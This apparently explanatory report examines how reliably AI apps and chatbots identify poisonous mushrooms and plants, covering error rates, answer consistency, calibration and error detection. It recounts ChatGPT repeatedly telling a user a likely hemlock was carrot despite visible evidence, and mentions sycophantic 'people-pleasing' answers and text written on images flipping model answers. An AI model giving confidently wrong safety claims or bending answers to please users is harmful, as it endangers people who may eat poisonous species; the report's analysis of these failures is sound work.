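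Snake ID misidentified 42% of the venomous snakes as harmless species and Frog Identifier 4%. AI.Nature made no such errors, but only because its coverage was zero. The test included no harmless snakes, so an app that called every snake venomous would have avoided the dangerous error completely, and the results would not have shown how often it raised false alarms.

Here the more accurate of the two working apps was also the safer one. This is probably the usual pattern, though it isn't guaranteed, because a model that distinguishes species well will also tend to distinguish poisonous species from edible ones.

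### Why a more accurate tool can be more dangerous

Suppose that two tools each receive photographs of 900 edible mushrooms and 100 poisonous ones. All the numbers here are invented. Tool A names 855 of the edible mushrooms correctly and confuses the other 45 with different edible species. It names 50 of the poisonous mushrooms correctly, gives 10 the name of another poisonous species, and calls 40 edible. Its accuracy is

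(855 + 50) / 1,000 = 90.5%

and its false-edible rate is 40 / 100 = 40%.

Tool B names 630 of the 900 edible mushrooms correctly, mistakes 180 for other edible species and calls 90 poisonous. Of the 100 poisonous mushrooms, it names 60 correctly, mistakes 35 for other poisonous species and calls 5 edible. Its accuracy is 69% and its false-edible rate is 5%. Tool A is much more accurate, but it calls eight times as many poisonous mushrooms edible. Tool B's main fault is that its users throw away 90 edible mushrooms. A score that penalized poisonings more than wasted mushrooms would rank Tool B first.

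Tool A scores higher overall because nine tenths of the mushrooms in the test are edible, so its high accuracy on those outweighs its low accuracy on poisonous ones. Developers can easily end up with such a tool if they train it on the species people photograph most and then select the version with the highest overall accuracy.

The false-edible rate still isn't quite the risk that a forager takes. Someone who has just read the name of an edible species wants to know how likely it is that the mushroom is poisonous anyway. If p is the share of poisonous mushrooms among those that people photograph, f the false-edible rate, and g the share of edible mushrooms that the tool names as some edible species, then

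P(poisonous | named as edible) = fp / (fp + g(1 − p))

The Gemini models had a false-edible rate of 12%. If g, the share of edible mushrooms that they call edible, is 95% and 2% of the mushrooms that people photograph are poisonous, about one in 390 "edible" answers is for a poisonous mushroom. If 20% are poisonous, it is one in 33. In a season like the Californian autumn of 2025, when death caps came up in large numbers, an app that a forager had used safely for years could therefore become much more dangerous, even though the app itself had not changed.

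People also trust an accurate tool more. Nobody is likely to eat something identified by an app that is wrong nine times in ten, because its mistakes show up on the first walk. If an app is wrong one time in seven and its errors are independent, nearly half of new users would find that their first five names were all correct. They might then reasonably conclude that it works and stop checking. Dimitrova and colleagues worry about this false reassurance, which they think could also lead people to delay getting medical help. They judge the accuracy of mushroom apps too low for safe use and would keep them as educational aids. Tests on photographs can't show how much trust rises with accuracy, or whether it rises fast enough to cancel the benefit of fewer errors.

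### Photographs

According to the Sentinel-Times, accuracy falls sharply when undergrowth hides part of the mushroom, when the light is poor, when the mushroom is still a button, or when someone has cleaned it for the kitchen. Cleaning matters most for safety, because people who photograph a mushroom on the chopping board are closer to eating it than people who photograph it in the woods, and they may already have washed off the soil and cut away the base of the stem, where a death cap's volva would be. A test that uses photographs taken by keen naturalists will therefore tend to underestimate the error rate for cooks.

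Accuracy also depends on which part of the plant the photograph shows. Campbell and colleagues found that, across all six apps, the first suggestion was correct for 55% of flower photographs and 43% of leaf photographs. Seek's accuracy was 52% on flowers and 23% on leaves. Someone gathering wild greens in spring often has only leaves to photograph.

Most tests submit one picture at a time, but a Californian fungus project that Quesma cites asks contributors for at least three of each find. Quesma's results may therefore underestimate how well the models could perform for a careful user with several good pictures.

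### Regions and species lists

Quesma added a hint that the photograph came from Denmark, but it did not improve the models' answers. This is a little surprising, since details of habitat and season improved the FungiTastic classifier. Perhaps the models had already inferred that the setting was northern European woodland, or knowing the country rules out too few species.

A Danish dataset also can't test for every fatal confusion. Quesma's 55 species don't include the western destroying angel of California, *Amanita exitialis* of southern China, or the paddy straw mushroom, which the Canberra victims thought they had found. A model with a 12% false-edible rate on northern European mushrooms could have a much higher or lower rate in Guizhou or Melbourne.

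Classifiers also make errors because they can name only the species on a fixed list. In 2021, Picek and colleagues looked up how many species popular mushroom apps recognised and found one that covered 210, another that covered 530, and a third, Mushroom Identificator, that covered 900. North America alone has more than 5,000 fleshy mushroom species, according to US Food and Drug Administration figures cited by Claypool. About 15 are known to be deadly and another 60 toxic, but nobody has tested the vast majority for toxicity. A test that uses only species from an app's own list doesn't show how the app handles species it cannot name, which foragers will regularly find.

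The choice of species probably explains much of the gap between the best and worst published results. Botany One's *Plant ID Apps Can Match Expert Botanists at Species Recognition* (2024) reports a test by Michael Rzanny and colleagues in which Flora Incognita correctly named the plant in 98.8% of 842 photographs that experts had already identified. Experts can only identify a plant if the photograph shows enough of it, so a test set built this way may leave out the unidentifiable pictures that ordinary users take.

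Common (2026), in *The Best Fungi Identificaton Apps*, suspects that his earlier comparison of eight plant apps overrated them because most of the species were easy to recognise. Other comparisons contradict each other. Campbell and colleagues ranked Pl@ntNet first but cite an evaluation for schools by Bilyk and colleagues in which Google Lens named 92.6% of the plants correctly and Pl@ntNet only 55%. Bilyk and colleagues advised against using Pl@ntNet.

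Laboratory models often score higher than consumer apps. *Explainable deep learning ensemble framework for accurate classification of wild poisonous mushroom* reports 95.67% accuracy for four models working together. In *A Comparative Analysis of CNN Architectures, Fusion Strategies, and Explainable AI*, the best single model chose correctly among seven similar species of inky cap 89.35% of the time. These results are useful to engineers, but they are weak evidence of how well an app would identify whatever people photograph in a forest. A model that knows seven species has only six possible wrong answers for each photo of one of them, and a model that knows only poisonous species can't call a poisonous mushroom edible, however badly it performs.

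Developers' own figures deserve even less weight. The App Store listing for *Mushroom Identifier* claims 95.07% accuracy across more than 5,000 mushroom species. It also invites users to upload a photo of an insect and promises information from the best entomologists, so the developer seems to have adapted the text, possibly including the accuracy figure, from an insect app.

### How people do without a tool

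*Low fungal knowledge and limited identification skills* describes a survey of German laypeople, who on average identified 2 of 12 local fungi and judged the edibility of 36% correctly. Gemini's 64% comes from different species and photographs, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Still, a leading chatbot probably now names mushrooms better than most people who have never studied them.

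Some of those people, though, would never eat a wild mushroom unless an app had identified it as edible. Without the app, they would leave the mushroom where it is, which carries no risk of poisoning. People who eat wild mushrooms anyway would otherwise rely on their own judgement, and for them a good tool might prevent more poisonings than it causes. Testing that would require giving the same photographs to foragers with and without the tool, and counting how many poisonous mushrooms each group would have cooked.

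## Why the same picture gets different answers

Rosemurgey (2026), in *Woman 'nearly died' after ChatGPT gave her incorrect advice over poisonous plant*, describes a video in which a YouTuber called Kristi told her Instagram followers about a friend's chat with ChatGPT and showed screenshots of it. The friend uploaded a photograph of a plant and asked what it was. ChatGPT answered that it looked like carrot foliage and pointed to the "finely divided and feathery leaves". It also listed look-alikes, including poison hemlock, a relative of the carrot that can kill people who eat it. When the friend asked directly whether the plant was hemlock, ChatGPT repeatedly told her that it wasn't. She sent another photograph, and ChatGPT replied that the plant lacked hemlock's smooth, hollow stems with purple blotches, although the picture appeared to show them.

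The plant was probably poison hemlock. Google Lens gave that name as soon as Kristi submitted the same photograph, and the blotched stems fit, but none of the press accounts mentions a botanist. Nobody seems to have eaten any of it, since Kristi said her friend "knew to ask me" and that there would otherwise have been deaths. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT 'Nearly Kills' Woman After Falsely Claiming Poisonous Plant is Safe* begins by stating that the woman ate a life-threatening meal, which Kristi's words don't support, but later calls the episode a close call.

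The friend then gave ChatGPT the same photographs again, and this time it immediately told her that the plant was poisonous. Rosemurgey writes that the friend used a different ChatGPT window on her phone, while IBTimes UK and the website Supercar Blondie report that she used another device. A second device could help explain the changed answer, because it could mean a different account, different settings or a different version of the model.

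Consistency is how often a tool gives the same answer when someone submits the same specimen or picture again, so tests that submit each photograph once can't measure it. Several things can reduce consistency, and the provider can remove only some of them.

### Chance in the choice of words

A chatbot usually picks each token at random, so one with a probability of 40% comes up in about 40% of attempts. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how much chance is involved. If the model gives token i a raw score zᵢ, the token's probability is

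pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose that at a temperature (T) of 1, "carrot" has a probability of 60% and "hemlock" 40%. At T = 0.5, "carrot" rises to 69%. As T approaches zero, "carrot" approaches 100%, and at zero the software always takes the most probable token.

One unlucky pick can also affect the rest of the answer. Feathery leaves are typical of both plants, so ChatGPT could have cited them as evidence for either name.

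A provider can remove this source of variation by setting the temperature to zero. Classifiers don't vary in this way because they rank species by score, with no random choice.

### Other people's requests

Even at a temperature of zero, the same question can produce different text. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces this to rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so adding them in a different order can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Servers process users' requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order of the additions, so a forager's answer can depend on how many other people are using the chatbot at that moment.

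A large Qwen model produced 80 different texts when given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

With a photograph, rounding matters mainly when two names are almost tied. It could decide between carrot at 50.01% and hemlock at 49.99%, but it is very unlikely to overturn a 60–40 lead directly. Rounding affects models more when they write long reasoning before answering, because an early difference can change the reasoning that follows. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports this effect and finds that answers also change with the number and version of the graphics chips.

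Providers can remove the batching effect too. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, and all 1,000 texts came out the same. In a speed test on a smaller model, an improved version of this method took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the method to SGLang, a program for running language models on servers. Leaving the variation in keeps the model faster, which is a reasonable choice for most uses of a chatbot.

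### A different model under the same name

Providers also change their models after release. OpenAI periodically updated a version of ChatGPT first released in 2024, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI. Someone who photographs the same plant in May and again in June may therefore be using two models without knowing it. A chat service can also route requests, sending some to one model and some to another, perhaps a cheaper one.

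In Quesma's follow-up to its mushroom test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol correctly identified 42% of the mushrooms, GPT-5.6 Terra 35% and GPT-5.6 Luna 30%, all from the same 1,040 photographs. At those rates, if a service sent a forager's picture to Luna instead of Sol, the chance of a correct name would fall by 12 percentage points, and the forager might see no sign of the switch.

A model update can change many answers even if overall accuracy hardly moves. Claude Fable 5 scored 53% and its successor, Fable 5.1, scored 51%. The new version may have lost about 20 correct answers and kept the rest, or it may have lost 120 and gained 100 new ones.

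Providers could keep old model versions available and show which one produced each answer. Using the same version permanently would also preserve its errors, so a foraging app would do better to record the version with each answer and test every update on deadly species before releasing it.

### Cropping, compression and a few pixels

People often submit an altered file, thinking it is the same picture. Messaging apps compress photographs, phones crop them, and identification tools shrink them before analysis. The older model LLaVA-1.5 reduces every picture to 336 by 336 pixels. At that size, a mushroom stem base that was 100 pixels wide in a photograph 4,000 pixels wide is only about 8 pixels wide, which leaves little detail for recognising a volva.

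Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, measured how small changes affect a model's answers when random sampling is turned off. In one example, a model answered "yes" when asked whether a picture contained two monarch butterflies, but "no" after they shifted the picture two pixels to the left. They also tested two older commercial models on 560 pictures. For each kind of change, the table gives the share of pictures for which at least one such change altered the answer.

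| Change to the picture | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Shifting it sideways by up to 16 pixels | 19% | 17% |
| Cropping or padding it by up to 16 pixels | 18% | 17% |
| Rotating it by 30 degrees | 15% | 16% |
| Shrinking it to 90% of its size | 8% | 6% |
| Writing a short phrase such as "Answer Yes" across it | 92% | 41% |

Some questions were about direction, so rotating the picture could legitimately change the answer. Shifting a picture or cropping it slightly rarely removes anything relevant. The effect of adding text to the picture is worrying for anyone who submits a photo saved from a foraging group with somebody's guess printed on it, although the researchers added instructions rather than species names.

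Not all of these flips were between nearly tied answers. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' examples, shifting a picture by a few pixels could change an answer's probability a lot. Answers were also steady for most pictures and very unsteady for some, which is why disagreement can help detect errors. For one Qwen model, 7% of the altered versions changed the answer. If those changes had fallen at random, the 27 alterations of each picture would have changed the answer at least once for about 86% of pictures, but they did so for only 36%.

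A provider can process every upload the same way and combine the answers for several crops of the image, but it can't restore detail that a messaging app discarded before the upload. The study did not test compression, so its figures for shrinking images are only a rough guide to how forwarding a photograph would affect the answers.

### A new angle or different light

A second photograph of the same specimen can justify a different answer. A death cap photographed from above may look like an edible brittlegill, while a side view can show its ring and volva. The Californian fungus project asks for three pictures, showing the mushroom where it grows, the cap, and the stem and gills. A model shown these one at a time should give different answers, or at least different levels of confidence.

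Inconsistent answers under different lighting are harder to justify, because the species hasn't changed. *PARC* (2025), a study of how vision-language models respond to altered pictures and questions, found that lighting changes were among the most disruptive visual changes it tested. But colour helps identify mushrooms, and yellowish evening light can hide the difference between a green cap and a brown one.

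The provider can't remove this variation, but it can ask for more views and assess them together. Kristi's friend sent a second photograph, which according to Rosemurgey showed the purple blotches. The mistake was giving it the same answer as the first.

### The wording of the question

Quesma's original test required models to answer with only a list of Latin names. In the follow-up, Quesma also asked nine models "What mushroom is that?" about 360 photographs of 19 poisonous species and let them answer freely. Most models named about as many correctly as before, but the share of correct names fell from 54% to 32% for GPT-6 Astra, from 36% to 28% for Claude Opus 5, and from 25% to 17% for Claude Sonnet 5.

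This doesn't mean that Astra recognised mushrooms less well when the question was friendlier, because a free answer can stop at a genus or decline to choose, while a required list forces a guess. Scoring also affects such comparisons. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) shows that common evaluation methods can inflate or underestimate models' performance. One problem it identifies is that evaluators discard answers outside the permitted list of names.

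Smaller differences in wording can also matter. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) asked for the colour of an object in eight ways, such as "What color is this?" and "Identify the color". For three small open models, all eight answers agreed in 81.7% of cases on average. A larger model, InternVL-26B, had a success rate of 55–57% when the question began with "Can you tell me" or "Describe", compared with more than 76% for the other wordings.

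Opposite questions were even harder. When the researchers asked which object was smaller instead of which was larger, agreement with the original answer was close to chance. PARC also found that replacing a word with its opposite reduced consistency almost to chance. A forager who asks both "Is this edible?" and "Is this poisonous?" should likewise get opposite answers, but nobody seems to have tested whether the leading chatbots give them for mushrooms.

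A dedicated identification app can remove most of this variation by sending the same question with every picture. A general chatbot can't easily do that, because it has to respond to what people ask.

### Earlier conversation

Everything earlier in a chat, including the chatbot's own replies, affects its next answer. By the time Kristi's friend asked about hemlock, the conversation contained a confident explanation of why the plant was a carrot. ChatGPT also encouraged her to label the plant as carrot in case it was in a shared garden at the school where she works. A new chat would normally contain none of this, which may be enough to explain the different answer.

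Text can outweigh a picture even if the model generally relies more on pictures. In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) found that they could predict models' choices by treating the text, the image and the model's prior expectations as separate pieces of evidence, with a bias towards text or image. Without the bias, the odds multiply. Suppose a photograph favours hemlock over carrot by 3 to 2, and a remark about a vegetable garden favours carrot by 4 to 1. The combined odds are (2 / 3) × 4 = 8 to 3 in favour of carrot, a probability of 73%.

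Models differ in how they handle such conflicts. In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) gave models a picture of a dog with the caption "A photo of a cat". Some tended to report what the picture showed even when asked about the caption, and others did the reverse.

Chatbots also tend to agree with their users. Qianlong's *用AI鉴别毒蘑菇，结果人进了ICU……AI为啥会掉链子？* (2026), an article by fact-checkers in Hangzhou, attributes some identification errors to a "people-pleasing" tendency to fit answers to what the user wants. Someone who writes "I've found chanterelles for dinner!" may therefore get a different answer from someone who only asks for the name. This is plausible, but the experiments with conflicting text and pictures support it only indirectly, because they tested captions rather than messages from users hoping for a particular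 answer.

A tendency to agree with the user doesn't explain the hemlock case very well. The friend herself raised the possibility of hemlock, but the chatbot kept to its first answer.

A provider could reduce the influence of earlier conversation by having the model name the species from the photograph alone before it reads the chat. Developers can also train models to disagree with users when the evidence contradicts them. But removing the conversation completely would discard useful evidence about the species, such as a user's remark that a mushroom grew under an oak.

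### Equally accurate models that disagree

Models with the same overall accuracy can give different answers in individual cases, which is called predictive multiplicity. For example, if two tools each name 90 of 100 photographs correctly but each fails on a different ten, they disagree on 20 photographs.

The same picture can get different answers because a set of training photographs rarely determines a single best model. Developers who train the same model twice, starting from different random numbers, can get two versions that score equally well but give different answers for borderline pictures. If they release only one version, users will see consistent answers, but for some pictures the answer will depend on which version the developers happened to choose. Users won't see the other version's answers, even though the choice doesn't show that those answers were wrong.

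Quesma published several models' answers to the same photographs. It picked the examples to make a point, and the models were not equally accurate, but the answers show that models can disagree about a mushroom's name and still make the same mistake about whether it is edible. For a photograph of a brown roll-rim, which is deadly, five of the eight answers were shiitake, two were scaly sawgill and one was shaggy parasol. Only 11 of the 28 pairs of answers (39%) agree on the name. All eight answers made the dangerous mistake of naming an edible species, though seven included a warning.

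The answers for a photograph of fool's funnel, another deadly mushroom, also differed on whether it was edible. Three favoured fool's funnel, four favoured edible species such as the snowy waxcap or field mushroom, and one declined to choose. Comparing several chatbots would have alerted the user to the danger here, but not with the brown roll-rim, where the competing answers were all edible species.

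The Hangzhou fact-checkers ran a similar test after two news stories. A man in Zhejiang went into intensive care after an AI tool labeled his wild mushrooms non-toxic, and a woman in Hong Kong threw away a cooked dish after an AI tool identified a small crab in it as highly poisonous. The fact-checkers submitted one mushroom picture to several AI tools. Some replied that the mushroom was poisonous, some gave only a genus, and some explained how to identify it. All the replies included safety advice.

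Qianlong calls these replies slightly different, which seems fair. They don't necessarily contradict each other, since a mushroom can belong to the genus named in one reply and also be poisonous, as stated in another. The article doesn't name the tools or the species, and it doesn't report submitting the picture to any tool twice. The test therefore shows variation between tools, but doesn't measure how consistent any one of them is.

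### How often repeated answers agree

Researchers have measured consistency more carefully on other kinds of pictures. In *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026), models had to report the direction of symbols on eye-test charts. Two people sent identical charts and questions to the same model in the same mode. Their results always matched for Claude's fast mode and for the slower "thinking" modes of GPT and Grok, but matched on only 60% of charts for Claude's thinking mode and 50% for Grok's fast mode.

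The study also compared two wordings of the question. Claude gave the same answer to both wordings on every chart, while Grok's fast mode did so on 42% of charts. Gemini's answers matched on 75% of charts in fast mode and 50% in thinking mode, so extra reasoning doesn't always make answers more consistent. These percentages are consistent with a set of 12 charts. If there were 12, each chart would account for about 8 percentage points, and the smaller differences would mean little.

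*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) ran five models three times on 50 medical images. It measured agreement between runs with kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. GPT-5 averaged 0.64, OpenAI's o3 0.61, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.53, Grok-4 0.41 and Claude Opus 4.1 about zero.

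Claude's result looks like random guessing, but a model that is almost always wrong can produce the same figure. Suppose it gets one case in 50 right in each run, and a different one each time. Two runs then agree on 48 of the 50 cases, or 96%. Chance agreement is 0.02² + 0.98² = 96.08%, so kappa is about −0.02, even though the runs are very consistent in the ordinary sense.

Text-only tests find much steadier results, partly because they measure overall accuracy rather than whether each answer stays the same. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) gave models the same project management questions five times, and accuracy varied by no more than 1.6 percentage points between runs. The paper warns that low variability does not mean the answers are correct. Accuracy can also stay the same while answers change, because a model can get ten questions right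 that it previously missed and miss ten that it previously got right.

*Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) measured how similar in meaning whole answers to 15 questions about bird flu were, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5 scored 0.932 when the researchers repeated the same prompt and 0.962 when they reworded it, so rewording apparently added no extra variation. Gemini 3 Flash scored about 0.97 in both cases. These scores are not the percentage of answers that matched, so two long paragraphs about feathery leaves could score close to 1 even if one ended in "carrot" and the other in "hemlock".

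### Ten submissions of one photograph

For a forager, it is more useful to count the species names. Suppose that someone submits one photograph of poison hemlock ten times and gets "wild carrot" six times and "hemlock" four times. Ten answers form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs. Both answers are "wild carrot" in 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 pairs and "hemlock" in 4 × 3 / 2 = 6 pairs. The agreement is therefore

(15 + 6) / 45 = 21 / 45 = 47%

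If these ten answers are typical, a single query has a 60% chance of giving the dangerous answer, "wild carrot". With six answers of "hemlock" and four of "wild carrot", pairwise agreement would still be 47%, but the risk would be 40%. Pairwise agreement measures only how much the answers vary, so a forager would still need to know which answer is right.

Asking twice helps only sometimes. The chance of getting two different answers is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48%, and an attentive user would see the disagreement as a sign that something is wrong. The chance of getting "wild carrot" both times is 36%, and a user who gets that result is likely to feel more confident than before.

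Now suppose the provider sets the temperature to zero and removes the effects of batching. If "wild carrot" is the model's most probable answer, the model gives it for all ten submissions. Agreement rises from 47% to 100%, and the chance of the dangerous answer rises from 60% to 100%. The model's uncertainty about the plant hasn't changed, but the user can no longer discover it by asking again.

On another photograph, "hemlock" might be ahead by 60% to 40%, and always giving the most probable answer would make every answer right. Doing so may therefore improve accuracy on average. It also lets engineers reproduce a reported error and test whether they have fixed it. But consistency alone is a poor target. *Test-Time Consistency in Vision Language Models* (2025) combines it with correctness in a harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either value is low. A model with 100% consistency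 and 40% correctness would score 57%, compared with 70% for an ordinary average.

If Kristi's friend got two different answers only because of random sampling, and "carrot" was the more probable one, a perfectly repeatable ChatGPT would have answered "carrot" in both windows.

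## Detecting an unreliable answer

Software that identifies a wild mushroom from a photograph cannot check its answer against the true species, so it has to use other signals to estimate how likely the answer is to be wrong. Researchers have used the model's scores, the confidence stated in its written answer, repeated and altered queries, and the answers of other models. Most of these signals measure how much the answers vary or how evenly the scores are divided among species, so they work poorly for detecting an error that a model makes every time with a high score.

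### How to judge a confidence score

A confidence score is a number meant to say how likely an answer is to be right. Calibration is the match between such scores and the results: of all answers with a score of 0.8, 80% should be right. To measure it, researchers usually sort a model's answers into bins by score and calculate the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy in bin b − average score in bin b|

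Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total. Suppose 100 answers fall into two bins. The first has 60 answers with an average score of 0.9, and 48 of them are right. The second has 40 answers with an average score of 0.6, and 20 of them are right. The accuracy is 0.8 in the first bin and 0.5 in the second. The average score is 0.1 higher than the accuracy in both bins, so the ECE is 0.1.

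A score can have a low ECE and still not be useful. If a model is right 70% of the time and gives every answer a score of 0.7, its ECE is zero, but the score can't separate right answers from wrong ones. Researchers therefore also report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUROC of 1 means every right answer has a higher score than every wrong one.

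A tool's confidence scores can also be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated on deadly species. Suppose a tool gives 1,000 answers a score of 0.95 and 950 of them are right, so the score matches its overall accuracy. If 30 of the photographs show deadly species and the tool names only 12 of those correctly, its accuracy on deadly species is 40%, despite the score of 0.95.

### The classifier's top score

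A classifier already computes a score for every species on its list, so the top score, or the gap between the top two, can serve as a confidence score with almost no extra computation. If the straw mushroom gets 0.50 and the death cap 0.48, the gap is 0.02. If the straw mushroom gets 0.50 and a hundred harmless species share the rest equally, the top score is the same but the gap is about 0.5. For a forager, the score of the highest-ranked deadly species may matter more than either number.

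Classifiers tend to give scores that are too high. N'gadi, Laviale and colleagues (2026), in *On the Benefits of Uncertainty Estimation for Species Classification*, trained a classifier on microscope images of 759 kinds of diatom, a single-celled alga. It named 95% of the test specimens correctly, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.117. They corrected the scores by temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a number T before the softmax. The best T, found on separate images, was 2.12. If all but two species have negligible scores, this T changes scores of 0.95 and 0.05 to about 0.80 and 0.20. The order of the species stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

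Scaling reduced the ECE to 0.055, which is still large for a model that is wrong only 5% of the time, but the scores were good enough to help decide which answers to accept. When the researchers accepted only answers with a score of at least 0.934, this left 66.2% of the specimens. On those, the classifier's macro-F1, which weights rare and common species equally, was 99.01%, compared with 90.35% on all specimens. The remaining specimens, including many rare species and ambiguous shapes, went to experts.

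The top score is most useful for detecting errors when the picture resembles two species on the list about equally. It doesn't detect errors where the visible features fit the wrong species better, such as when soil hides a death cap's volva.

### Species that are not on the list

The top score can also be high when the pictured species wasn't in the classifier's training data. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant disease images, cites a theoretical result that a common type of neural network can give arbitrarily high scores to unfamiliar inputs. To catch these cases, some detectors use the raw pre-softmax scores, which don't have to add up to 1. Others measure how far the new picture's features are from those of the training pictures of the species it was matched to.

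Such detectors are much better at rejecting a photograph of a shoe than an unlisted mushroom that looks like a listed one, although missing the mushroom is more dangerous. Detection also depends on the training pictures. In *Improving Wildlife Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), a study of African animals, the top score detected unfamiliar species better with a model first trained on general photographs than with models first trained on animals.

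Developers can also add an "unknown" class and train it on examples. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) tested this with a model trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as the unknown examples. The model correctly treated bottles and cans as unknown, but it failed on hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than cups. A mushroom app would need unknown examples that resemble the unlisted species its users will find.

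Wang, Lei and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeepTaxon* that raising a threshold to reject more unfamiliar species also rejects more familiar ones. Their system instead retrieves reference photographs of the most similar species. A vision-language model then compares them with the new picture and can answer that none match. This takes much more computation than checking a score against a threshold, since the model has to process many pictures for each query.

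FungiTastic allows a realistic test of detectors that flag unfamiliar mushroom species. Picek and colleagues included species in its test set that nobody had recorded in the Danish project when the training data were collected, and labelled them "unknown". But these detectors can't help with the best-known fatal confusion, mistaking a death cap for an edible mushroom, because death caps are probably among the species that any serious mushroom app already covers.

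### Confidence in words and token probabilities

A chatbot has no fixed list of species to score. Its developer can instead ask it to state a confidence score in its answer, which adds a few words, or use the probabilities of the tokens it wrote. Token probabilities take almost no extra computation, but not every provider gives outside developers access to them.

*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) compares the two signals on 100 food photographs with four possible names each. The tests used clean photographs and versions with six kinds of damage, such as compression, blur and darkness, at three strengths. The average stated confidence of one small model, Qwen2-VL, was between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition. In the darkest pictures its accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, slightly below chance, but its average stated confidence was still 0.87.

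Ferdous concludes that token probabilities are a better signal of an unreliable answer than stated confidence, with an AUROC of 0.92 against 0.49 on clean photographs. But the model got only one of those 100 photographs wrong, so the comparison depends on a single error. Under the strongest glare it made 13 errors, and token probabilities still did better, with 0.91 against 0.69. In the darkest pictures it made 78 errors, and neither signal was much use, with 0.62 for token probabilities and 0.68 for stated confidence. Ferdous recommends checking picture quality before the model answers, which would suit an app that people use in dark woods.

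Token probabilities did worse on open-ended questions. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (Huy, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested five vision-language models on questions that combine a picture with everyday knowledge. AUROC ranged from 0.51 to 0.63 for token probabilities and from 0.58 to 0.70 for stated confidence. One reason may be that the same open-ended answer can be worded in many ways, which divides its probability among the wordings.

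Some of the error in a model's stated confidence is easy to correct. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.16 to 0.27 for stated confidence, compared with 0.03 to 0.11 for temperature-scaled scores. After the researchers adjusted each stated number to match the accuracy they had measured on separate questions, the ECE of stated confidence fell to between 0.005 and 0.032. This adjustment can lower an overconfident "90%" to "70%", but it can't show which of two answers stated at "90%" is more likely to be correct.

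Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* that a model's stated confidence barely depended on its written reasoning, and that calibration training could weaken the connection further. A chatbot may therefore write that it can't see the base of the stem and still report high confidence in its identification. *VL-Calibration* (2026) trains models to give separate confidence scores for what they see and for how they reason from it. This would be useful for mushrooms, where the uncertainty is often about a part that isn't visible.

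### Removing the evidence

A model's confidence score should fall when the picture shows less. Ortiz (January 2026) tested this on video in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 300 five-option multiple-choice questions about short clips. A third asked what the clip showed, a third about the order of events, and a third why or how something happened. The model first received up to 18 frames from each clip and then only 6, and had to state its confidence each time. In separate queries, Ortiz also measured the probability the model gave to its preferred option.

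| | Up to 18 frames | 6 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Median stated confidence | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.832 | 0.804 |
| Average probability of the preferred option | 0.870 | 0.876 |
| Errors among all answers | 23.6% | 27.4% |
| Share of questions answered at a threshold of 0.71 | 63.7% | 53.7% |
| Errors among those answers | 9.4% | 9.3% |

Ortiz concludes that the model doesn't detect when its evidence is insufficient, because its confidence hardly changed after two thirds of the frames were removed. But, as Ortiz acknowledges, those frames may have held much less than two thirds of the useful information. Errors rose by only 3.8 percentage points and average stated confidence fell by 2.8 points, so confidence roughly followed accuracy. The threshold also still worked, since the model answered fewer questions and its error rate on those stayed at about 9%.

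Two other results support Ortiz's conclusion better. When the model saw frames from only the first half of each clip, its accuracy in the separate queries fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, while the average probability of its preferred option fell only from 0.871 to 0.861. On questions about what the clip showed, the type closest to species identification, the model answered 81 of 100 at the threshold in both conditions, but its errors rose from 6 to 11. That increase could be chance, and the study covers one older model and one dataset.

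Researchers could run a similar test on mushrooms by hiding the stem in photographs and checking whether a model's confidence falls. They could use FungiTastic, which outlines the cap, gills, pores, ring and stem in about 68,000 photographs.

### Repeated sampling and semantic entropy

Disagreement between repeated answers can also be a warning, but answers with different wordings can mean the same thing. "Wild carrot" and "Queen Anne's lace" are names for the same plant, so a program that compares only the text would wrongly count them as a disagreement.

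Semantic entropy addresses this by comparing meanings. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar published the method in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues described it in *Nature* in 2024 as a way to detect false answers from language models. *HalluScan* (2026) sets out the steps. The software collects K answers and uses a second language model to put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. If p_k is the share of answers in group k, the semantic entropy is

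H = −Σ p_k log p_k

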